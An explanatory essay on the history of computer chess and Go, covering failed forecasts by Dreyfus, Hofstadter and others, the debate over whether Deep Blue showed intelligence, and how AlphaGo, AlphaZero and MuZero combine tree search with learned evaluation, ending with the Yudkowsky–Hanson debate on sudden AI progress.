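Many people remember Dreyfus as the philosopher who said computers would never play chess. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reported that he had said in his 1992 book that formidable chess machines would always be science fiction. The day after Deep Blue's victory, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described Dreyfus's view in much the same way on the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dreyfus, also on the programme, said he had put up with this story for 35 years. He said he had only reported that in 1965 no computer could play even amateur chess, and had held from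 the beginning that a computer could in principle play at world-champion level.

The written record is less flattering to Dreyfus than that, though he never wrote that it was impossible. In 1965 he divided intelligent activities into four areas. He put Nim and noughts and crosses in an area that computers could master completely, and chess and Go in one that he thought they could manage "to only a small extent". He conceded that chess is as formal as Nim in principle, but said the difference in size amounted in practice to a difference in kind. In the short run he recommended that people and computers work together, and suggested that a player who zeroed in on a promising area and then had a machine count out the moves would be formidable. In the long run he expected progress to need a different sort of machine. In the 1979 passage he went further and called a champion program "in principle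 possible". The 1992 edition reprints that passage, so the Wilson Quarterly's version is wrong.

His more specific forecasts did badly in chess:

| Written | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Digital computers will manage games like chess and Go only to a small extent | Wrong for both games, though Go needed learned judgement |
| 1972 | The leading chess program has reached saturation, as one would expect from the limits of digital computers | Chess 4.5 won all five games in a class B section in 1976 |
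| 1979 | Without better search heuristics, programs won't look much further ahead than six or seven plies | Belle reached nine plies in tests published in 1983, and Deep Blue about 12 in 1997 |
| 1979 | In any field that rests on experience, some experts will go on beating the best programs | Wrong for chess by the mid-2000s |

MacHack, the program that he thought had stopped improving, had already beaten Dreyfus himself, by his own account "a rank amateur".

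In a 1965 footnote, Dreyfus wrote that programs without heuristics had done as well as or better than programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition and chess. He noticed this earlier than most programmers, and Slate and Atkin acted on the same lesson eight years later. Dreyfus took it as more evidence that chess needed something computers lacked. He did not conclude that programmers should stop imitating people and search more, because he thought the number of possibilities in chess would always defeat that approach.

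He was right that people would not give programs judgement by writing down rules. By 1992 he also thought that neural networks might have the missing ability. He welcomed them because they learn from examples of situations and responses, so nobody has to say which features matter.

### McCarthy and the racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", also thought chess programs had left out something important, but he thought programmers could have added it. His *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) reviewed Newborn's history of computer chess for *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory. It compared the field to what genetics might have become if, from 1910 on, geneticists had concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies. In that case, he wrote, "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

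McCarthy named three things people do that chess programs did not do, or had stopped doing. People drop unpromising moves without examining them. They also reason by analogy. An early Soviet program could skip a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but programs of the 1990s rejected the same moves millions of times each. And people split the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse them largely separately, and then ask how they affect each other. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32, where people would play nearly as well as before but programs like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply.

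He thought this third ability was "absolutely necessary" in Go, and that Go programs were weak because nobody knew how to give it to a computer. He also wrote that in Go even computers would have to discard some moves without examining them. He was right about this, since AlphaGo examined only a small share of the legal moves. But AlphaGo had no separate routine for dividing the board. Its networks took in the whole board at once, and if they learned to treat regions separately, nobody programmed them to.

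Other researchers also thought that they had learned too little from chess. The programme of the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at the main international AI conference, lists David Wilkins as arguing that Go was a better subject for research. Wilkins proposed a games tournament in which people could not tailor the evaluation function by hand, so that programs would have to learn. McCarthy proposed admitting only programs with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines. Neither idea replaced ordinary tournaments, and the incentive to build very fast chess programs remained.

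### Why Go was supposed to take a hundred years

Eleven weeks after Deep Blue's victory, the science writer George Johnson presented Go as a test for computers in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). David Fotland, a Hewlett-Packard engineer whose program, The Many Faces of Go, was among the strongest, told him, "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go," and said a program would have to "play smart like a person". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a Go enthusiast, thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Johnson wrote that if a computer ever beat a human champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

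Johnson gave two reasons why Deep Blue's method would fail at Go, one of which was the size of the search tree. To look 14 plies ahead, a chess program with good pruning has to consider 50 or 60 billion positions, and a Go program about ten thousand trillion. (He called this seven plies, counting a move and its reply as one, and the newspaper printed a correction.) At Deep Blue's speed, searching that far for a single move takes about five minutes in chess and a year and a half in Go.

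Hsu's extra pruning weakens these figures, since it would cut the same 14 plies of Go to about 113 million positions, which Deep Blue could search in half a second. Johnson's other reason was better. Go positions are hard to score, so even a program that finished the search could not identify the best final position. One stone can turn a large territory from one player's into the other's. Berliner told him that losing a pawn at world-champion level can decide nearly every chess game, while a Go player can lose a whole fight at the edge of the board and carry on elsewhere.

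Fotland had tried to write this judgement into his program by hand. The program recognised about 1,100 patterns, each of which suggested a sequence of moves, and about 200 broader ideas such as "attack a weak group". It used them to narrow some 200 legal moves to five or ten. According to Hut, a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and beat every existing program within a few months.

The argument for a long wait had four steps:

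1. A program cannot win at Go by brute-force search.
2. It therefore has to recognise patterns on the board, as expert players do.
3. Recognising such patterns takes the intuition that is the mark of human intelligence.
4. A program that beats the best players must therefore be close to human intelligence, which is a long way off.

The claim about brute force held up. Hsu's 2007 plan is the most serious attempt on paper to refute it, but no machine of that design became a champion. The claim about patterns also held up, because AlphaGo searched but relied on trained networks to judge moves and positions.

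The argument failed in the step from patterns to human intelligence. AlphaGo's networks could judge a Go position and do nothing else. In 1997, only people could read a Go board well, and people can do many other things, so it was natural to assume that a machine with the first ability would have the others. There was already some evidence against this assumption. TD-Gammon had learned excellent positional judgement in backgammon without coming anywhere near human intelligence, though backgammon then looked like a special case.

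Hut's estimate was also weak because it started from how badly programs played at the time. In October 1960 the NSS chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old who had just learned the game, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov less than 37 years later. A program's weakness at one date is little evidence of how fast later programs will improve. In Go, the equivalent win came 19 years after Johnson's article. Ing Chang-ki's foundation in Taiwan had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, but the offer expired in 2000.

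After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Johnson went back to Hut, who replied, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." Johnson reported the reply in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. He also revisited his own statement that a win at Go would signal real artificial intelligence, writing, "That doesn't seem so true anymore." Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told him that AlphaGo could not apply what it had learned even to a similar game with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where a person seems to need only a few.

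Johnson changed his standard after the event, but not arbitrarily. He had believed that only something like a human mind could do this, and he gave up that belief when a machine without one did it. He could equally have asked whether the human ability was as mysterious as he had thought, as others did about chess.

### Explaining away Deep Blue

After a program had won, commentators also used the distinction between calculation and judgement to argue that its victory did not show intelligence. This is part of a wider habit that AI researchers call the AI effect, in which people treat a task as a test of intelligence until a program can do it, then say the task didn't need intelligence.

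According to *Can Machines Think?* (1996), a Time cover story that followed Deep Blue's first match, nobody doubted that the machine could play chess, but many doubted that it could think, because it used brute force. *How Hard Is Chess*, an essay also in Time, held that Deep Blue no more had a mind "than a flowerpot has a mind". When a calculator does arithmetic, the essayist wrote, people conclude that arithmetic can be done without a mind, and they should conclude the same about chess. The philosopher John Searle also compared Deep Blue to a calculator, in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. His view was not an example of the AI effect, however, because his test for human intelligence was consciousness, and no result at chess could have met it.

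IBM encouraged the view that calculation could not replace judgement. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997) quotes the company's list of common questions, in which IBM's short answer to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence was "no". IBM added that "no formula exists for intuition".

In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), the columnist Charles Krauthammer distinguished between Deep Blue's two matches. He recalled the game the machine won in 1996. With its king under attack, it used two moves to capture a stray pawn, then got its pieces back just in time to prevent checkmate. No human player would have dared to do this, but Deep Blue had calculated that it was safe. "But that is all it was: tactics," Krauthammer wrote.

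Krauthammer thought the second game of the 1997 match was different. Kasparov had steered it into a closed position with few captures to calculate, where a player has to rely on a feel for the position, and the machine slowly squeezed him. Krauthammer wrote that calculation had become intuition and that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test for chess, meaning nobody watching the moves could have told the machine from a person. He was impressed that this had happened by accident, since Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, had said the team made no effort to emulate human thought. But the chess knowledge the team added between the matches came from people, so it was not entirely an accident that the machine played like one.

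Kasparov saw signs of intelligence in Deep Blue earlier than Krauthammer did, in a game that Krauthammer called mere tactics. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described Deep Blue giving up a pawn with no obvious way to win it back, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". In fact, the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would recover the pawn. Kasparov's positional judgement and Deep Blue's calculation therefore both favoured the same good move.

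Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel said on the NewsHour that Kasparov cared about performance. Friedel imagined a player hidden behind a curtain. If the curtain opens to reveal a person, he said, people call the play intelligent, but if it reveals a box, they call it number crunching.

### Whether Hofstadter moved the standard

Douglas Hofstadter is the clearest case, because he made his forecast in print long before Deep Blue. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and guessed that there would not. Programs might be able to beat anyone at chess, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than chess programs. Asked for a game, one of them might say that it was bored with chess and would prefer to talk about poetry. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist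 at New York University, quotes the forecast.

In February 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times (in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review), "I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised it didn't. Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but one could bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". Hofstadter thought music and literature were different because they needed a soul, and said he would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level.

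Hofstadter had changed his view of chess but not of general intelligence, which he still thought included getting bored and talking about poetry. He had assumed that only a mind with those abilities could play champion chess. Deep Blue had neither, so once it won, it made sense for him to revise his view of chess. Davis similarly concluded that events had thoroughly disproved the forecast but that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, since a reasoner who can step outside the game has abilities that Deep Blue lacked. Davis's evidence was that Kasparov had found the machine's weakness and used it to win the match. Kasparov could not do this a year later, a possibility Davis had allowed for.

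But Hofstadter then chose music and literature as tests much as he had chosen chess, because he could not imagine anything but a mind being good at them. He also began to judge programs by how they worked as well as by what they produced, though a critic who looks only at methods can discount any result. According to Stanford University, he held symposia there in 1997 on chess and Go, language, music and humour to examine whether programs in these fields reproduced human thought or got similar results by "techniques and tricks".

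In a 2023 podcast interview, Hofstadter said that Deep Blue, the Go programs, machine translation, and language models that could answer hard questions and write verse had achieved a series of goals he had thought were far out of reach. He found it traumatic to see some of his core beliefs collapse. He could have argued that writing had turned out not to need thought either, but he conceded that he had been wrong about the machines.

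### Dennett's reply

Dennett thought Deep Blue's critics were wrong about both people and machines. On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, he said it was time for the sceptics to start moving the goalposts and that Dreyfus was already doing so. He added that people would be very impressed by Deep Blue's intuition if nobody knew how it worked.

Dennett developed the argument in "Higher Games" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2007). After the match, many commentators had said that brute force was nothing like the way Kasparov chose his moves. Dennett answered that Kasparov's brain was, as far as anyone knew, "a massively parallel search engine" with excellent ways of ignoring unlikely branches. In his view, crediting Kasparov's intuition explains nothing, because it only means that Kasparov doesn't know how the good moves come to him. Individual neurons have no knowledge of chess, Dennett argued, so whatever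 they do must be brute force of some sort. He added that Deep Blue drew on its designers' analysis, much as Kasparov drew on centuries of analysis from books, coaches and other players.

People often do claim to know how grandmasters think when they only know how thinking feels. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this point in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). When people told him that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, he asked how they knew. He tended to agree that grandmasters don't search as Deep Blue does, and suggested that they might compare a position with 10,000 others they have studied. But he argued that a computer doing that would look just as mechanical as Deep Blue, because any real explanation of intelligence has to end in steps that are not themselves intelligent. He thought Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was narrow, not because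 its search was supposedly blind.

Like Hofstadter, McDermott ended by comparing Deep Blue to an aeroplane. Hofstadter had argued that a machine can bypass thought, just as a plane flies without flapping its wings, whereas McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies.

Dennett went further than McDermott when he called what the brain does search, because a brain may do a great deal of computation without generating many continuations. Comparing a position with remembered patterns is evaluation, however many neurons take part. Dennett was fair to write that nobody had ever described a way to do the work other than by computation, but computation need not involve search. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search does an enormous amount of arithmetic for each move without generating any replies. The critics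 may therefore have been right that Kasparov relied on something other than deep search, but this gave them no reason, as Dennett saw, to think a machine couldn't do it too.

On the NewsHour, Dennett had asked Dreyfus to name something that Cog, a humanoid robot Dennett was helping to build at MIT, would never be able to do. Dreyfus replied that Cog would never understand natural language if its programmers gave it symbolic rules. But he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent. This forecast was better than any he had made about chess, because the programs that later used language fluently were neural networks, as were the parts of AlphaGo that evaluated positions and moves.

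## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero combined search with learned evaluation

Go programs became strong in two stages. Around 2006, programmers stopped trying to write an evaluation function for Go and instead had their programs play random games to the end. Ten years later, DeepMind returned to evaluation, this time learned by neural networks, and used those networks to guide the same kind of search.

### Random playouts in place of an evaluation

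Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree unevenly, spending more effort on moves that have scored well so far. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 and wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto worked on a rival program, Fuego, at the University of Alberta. They described the method in 2014 in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* The program repeats these four steps, and each repetition is a simulation:

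1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the tree downwards, choosing a move at each position by a fixed rule, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new position there.
3. Playout: from that position it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Backup: it adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path back to the root, and forgets the moves of the playout.

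The selection rule has to divide time between moves that have done well and moves that the program has barely tried. A common rule, UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, gives each move the score

w/n + C · √(ln N / n)

In this formula, n is the number of simulations that went through the move, w is how many of those it won, N is the number that went through the position, and C is a constant. Suppose move A has won 60 simulations out of 100, move B has won 5 out of 10, and C is 1. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the next simulation goes to B, because its win rate is less certain. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins rather than the highest win rate, because winning 7 simulations out of 10 is much more likely to be luck than winning 65,000 out of 100,000.

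The playouts do the job that evaluation does in chess. If random games starting with one move are won 73% of the time and those starting with another 54% of the time, the program has a reason to choose the first, without anyone having to explain why it is better. The program also doesn't need the separate searches that Hsu planned for groups of stones, because it only has to count the score at the end of the game. A playout is strictly speaking a form of search, because it generates a continuation, but it follows one line to the end of the game, whereas alpha-beta search follows many lines to a limited depth.

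Random players are very bad at Go, so the result of a single playout is weak evidence about a position. Over thousands of playouts, the bad moves on both sides partly cancel out, and a group with plenty of room usually survives even random play. The search tree also corrects the playouts near the root, where it chooses moves instead of playing them at random. With unlimited time, UCT converges on the same value as minimax. The method is weakest in fights with only one correct reply, because random moves seldom find it.

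The strongest programs used some knowledge of Go. They guided their playouts with small patterns of stones, and some had learned from expert games which moves to try first.

### What Go programmers expected

MCTS improved Go programs quickly. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, rated the leading programs in a tournament with about five seconds a move. On their Elo scale, GnuGo, which used the older methods, scored 431, and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which used MCTS, scored 1,929.

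Against people, the programs did best on the small 9-by-9 board that beginners use. In August 2009 Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on that board. On the full 19-by-19 board the programs still needed a handicap of extra stones at the start. MoGo, a French program running on 800 processors of a supercomputer, was given nine extra stones and beat a professional. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional after being given four.

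The programmers were cautious about future progress. In *A New Benchmark For Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, around 2011), Müller said faster processors would not be enough with the methods of the time. He thought the field needed one or two more breakthroughs, and hoped for at least one in the next decade. Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's developers, doubted that a program would soon beat a top player, because he thought this would probably take much more abstract thinking than chess had. Schaeffer said in 2014 that ten years earlier he had not expected a program to beat a top player in his lifetime, but that he now found it plausible soon. Coulom guessed the same year that it was about ten years away.

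Coulom's guess of ten years was reasonable. After about nine years of Monte Carlo tree search, Crazy Stone was rated about 1,500 points above GnuGo, a gain of roughly 165 points a year. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908, so at that pace a program would have reached his level in about six years and that of the world's best players some years later. Progress had also slowed by 2014. But AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

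When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Fotland called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, but he and Schaeffer both predicted that Lee would beat the program. They were judging the October version, which had also lost two of five informal games to Fan Hui at a faster pace. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* later rated that version at 3,144 and the one that played Lee at 3,739, a gain of almost 600 points in five months.

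Müller's forecast holds up best, since the advance came more from a new idea than from faster processors. He had expected that idea to be a better way of searching local fights. For problems outside Go, he had suggested cutting simulations short and evaluating the position where they stopped, which is closer to what AlphaGo did. The advice he and his colleagues gave for Go in 2014 was "to skip the evaluation process entirely", but AlphaGo succeeded by evaluating positions.

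### AlphaGo's networks and its selection rule

AlphaGo's policy network takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. DeepMind trained it to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online server. It predicted the move correctly in 57% of positions outside its training data, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

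DeepMind then improved a copy of this network through self-play, adjusting it to favour the winning side's moves. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, an MCTS program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network estimates the expected result from a position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised the results, because consecutive positions differ by only one stone but share the same outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error became 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising.

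Both networks fit into the four steps of MCTS. When the search adds a position to the tree, the policy network supplies a prior probability P for each move there. At every position the search then chooses the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, n is their number, N is the number that went through the position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. Results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The second term is a bonus that is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

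AlphaGo scored each position at the edge of the search tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one playout. A much simpler policy chose the moves in the playout. It predicted expert moves only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

DeepMind used the original policy network for the priors because it worked better in the search than its self-play copy, although the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while self-play trains the network towards the single best one. A wider range can make up for lower accuracy when the network only has to suggest candidates.

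### Move 37

The policy network gave AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Because the network had learned from human games, this was an estimate of how often a strong human player would choose the move, not of how good it was.

An invented example shows how the selection rule can still arrive at such a move. Suppose the expected move, A, has a prior of 0.5, and every simulation through it returns +0.10, equivalent to a 55% chance of winning. The unlikely move, B, has a prior of 0.0001, but every simulation through it would return +0.20, or 60%. The other moves are bad enough to ignore, and an untried move starts with an average value of 0.

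| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Score of A | Visits to B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.348 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 49,500 | 49,500 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 (just ahead) |
| 49,501 | 49,500 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.256 |
| 100,000 | 49,500 | 0.116 | 50,500 | 0.200 |

At first B's bonus is too small for B to be tried, but it grows with every simulation that goes elsewhere, while A's bonus shrinks. After about 49,500 simulations B gets its first trial. The result is good, so B gets the next simulation and every later one. By 100,000 simulations B has more visits than A, so AlphaGo plays B, because it plays the most visited move. AlphaGo could easily run a search of this size, since each processor thread could run about 1,000 playouts a second and the version that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 processors.

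The prior therefore determines when the search first tries a move, and whether the search keeps trying it depends on the results. This avoids the main weakness of the selective chess programs of the 1960s and 1970s, which lost the best move for good if their screening test dropped it. AlphaGo is just as selective in how it spends its time, but it only postpones moves with low priors.

Postponing can still be harmful. Half of each simulation's result comes from a playout that ends in a win or a loss, so the first result for B would really be either +0.6 or −0.4. If it were −0.4, the rule would not return to B until about 4 million simulations. The example also leaves out a rescaling that AlphaGo applied to the network's probabilities before using them as priors.

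### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing the parts one at a time and rating the playing strength of each reduced version, with five seconds a move on a single machine. Versions without the policy network used a simpler policy, based on small patterns, for the prior probabilities of moves.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
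| Complete AlphaGo | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts only | 1,457 |

Removing AlphaGo's search and playing the policy network's top choice lowered its rating by 1,373 Elo points, more than removing either network. The learned parts mattered about as much, because search with only playouts was weaker than the policy network without search. Removing the policy network lowered the rating more than removing the value network. The value network provided a learned evaluation of positions, which no Go program had had at this level, but removing it lowered the rating by 474 points, compared with 713 for removing the playouts. The value network and the playouts evidently made different mistakes, since the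 version that used both to score positions beat every other version in at least 95% of games.

More hardware improved AlphaGo's play modestly. The version that ran on many machines had about 25 times as many processors and 22 times as many graphics chips as the single-machine version, and was rated 3,140, which was 250 points higher. That is roughly 55 points for each doubling of hardware, around half of what Newborn's rule gives for chess programs. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

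### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo's search was stronger than the policy network that guided it, which means its choices could serve as training data for a better policy network. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, was built around this idea. It learned without human games, used a single network that outputs both move probabilities and an expected result, and dropped playouts altogether. Starting from random weights, it repeated this loop:

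1. The program plays games against itself, choosing each move by an MCTS of 1,600 simulations. For every position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written π, and later the result of the game, z.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p come closer to π and its estimate v comes closer to z.
3. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

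The adjustment in step 2 reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the result. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third discourages large weights θ, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training examples. Suppose the search divided its 1,600 simulations among three moves as 1,200, 300 and 100, so π is 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The network had given these moves probabilities of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 and estimated the result at +0.2, and the player went on to win. Then the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is 1.42. If the network had matched the search exactly, the second term would have been 0.70, its minimum for this π. Training therefore pushes the network to give in one forward pass the answer that took the search 1,600 simulations.

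Because AlphaGo Zero learns by playing against itself, it could reinforce its own mistakes. Its corrections come from the rules of Go, which determine the winner of each finished game, and the search carries this information back to earlier moves. A search of 1,600 simulations would rarely try a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, so during self-play the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. The noise leads the search to try more of these unlikely moves, which it can still reject.

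After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips against the older program's 48. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders, long chains of forced captures, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them in their first lessons.

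A larger network that trained for 40 days separates the contributions of network and search more clearly than the 2016 tests:

| Program, five seconds a move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, starting from human games) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, no search | 3,055 |

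Using a single forward pass per move, AlphaGo Zero's network has an Elo rating of 3,055. That is 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat a professional using 176 graphics chips, so the network would be expected to score about 37% against it. Adding search raises the rating by 2,130 points. The network's own rating is also partly a product of search, because the network was trained entirely on games played with search.

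AlphaGo Master started from human games and kept handmade input features and playouts, yet its rating was only 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games and combined each with the same search. A more modern design added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Much of the improvement since the match against Lee therefore came from better networks, with or without human games.

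### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network for each game. It no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, since chess and shogi lack them, and it accounted for draws when estimating the expected result. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. Earlier programs that could play any game from its rules had mostly relied on plain MCTS, and Schaeffer and his colleagues reported in 2014 that no learning method had yet worked well for them.

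MCTS seemed unlikely to succeed in chess, because earlier MCTS chess programs had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues suggested in their 2017 chess paper that MCTS reduces the effect of a neural network's occasional large errors by averaging its evaluations. Minimax instead passes the largest errors up to the root. Suppose White can choose between four moves that are all really worth 0, and the network mistakenly scores one of them at +0.8. Minimax values the position at +0.8, but an average over equal numbers of visits gives +0.2. The explanation is plausible for AlphaZero, but neural networks can also work with alpha-beta search, and Stockfish now combines the two.

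In the match published in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers reported objections from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad said that because each side had exactly one minute a move, Stockfish could not use its rules for spending extra time at critical moments. He also said that the version was a year old, that it ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its 1 GB table of stored positions was far too small for that many threads. He expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) also reported the complaint about the time limit.

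Google used some 5,000 of its chips to generate AlphaZero's training games, but in the match AlphaZero ran on one machine with four of them, while Stockfish had 64 threads. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura confused training with play when he complained that AlphaZero had used Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. Romstad had a better objection, about the often-quoted four hours of training after which AlphaZero passed Stockfish. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one chip, and Romstad called the figure highly misleading given the hardware.

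A year later, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a rematch of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move to use as it liked, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

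Both sides had been partly right. AlphaZero was the stronger program, but its score fell from 64% of the points to 57%, which reduced its advantage from about 100 Elo points to about 52. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. The objection about hardware remained, because the programs ran on different kinds and there is no obviously fair way to equate them.

The most informative results came from matches in which AlphaZero had less thinking time than Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, AlphaZero still won, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined. McGourty notes that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of its time. The network's evaluation could therefore make up for a very large deficit in search, but not an unlimited one.

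Longer search also changed some of AlphaZero's move choices. In one position from the rematch, Silver and colleagues recorded the search tree as it grew from a hundred simulations to a million. The search explored advancing the c-pawn, but AlphaZero eventually advanced the d-pawn.

### MuZero

AlphaZero learned its evaluation but was given the rules. Its search used them to work out the position after each move, determine which moves were legal, and recognise the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced all three uses with a network.

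MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the current position, or the recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third turns a hidden state into move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The search runs much as in AlphaZero, but each point in the tree is a hidden state instead of a board.

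Training compares MuZero's predictions with what happened up to five moves later. A hidden state only has to keep information that helps predict good moves, results and rewards, even if that isn't enough to reconstruct the board. MuZero is still given the legal moves in the actual position and the winner of the game, but when it searches ahead it relies only on its learned model.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, while using a smaller network at each step. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where the best earlier programs had mostly learned to act without planning ahead. In Go, it played as well as a program given the exact rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds a move, a hundred times longer than in training.

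More search during play helped much less in Atari. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations a move and then levelled off, and the network did well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing its policy's choice. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. More search during training did help in Ms. Pac-Man, where networks trained with more simulations a move improved faster when all were tested with 50. Still, even six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for MuZero to learn to play well.

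## What AlphaGo was taken to show about AI in general

People were drawing conclusions about AI outside games before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol had finished. Some expected fast progress in almost everything, because AlphaGo had learned its judgement instead of getting it from programmers. Others saw a machine that could only play Go. A few thought the jump was smaller than it looked because DeepMind had used so many computers.

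### Yudkowsky's case for sudden progress

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that one AI project could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a small group with the right design might achieve this. Hanson expected AI to develop more like an economy, with many firms trading specialised components and adding knowledge a little at a time.

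AlphaGo looked to Yudkowsky like evidence for his side. DeepMind had taken tree search from earlier Go programs but, as far as he knew, very little of their detailed tuning, and it had bought nothing from the companies that sold those programs. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. The five months between the matches with Fan Hui and Lee also suggested to him that progress would come in jumps, with a company getting an exciting result, adding researchers and computing power, and having something much stronger a few months later.

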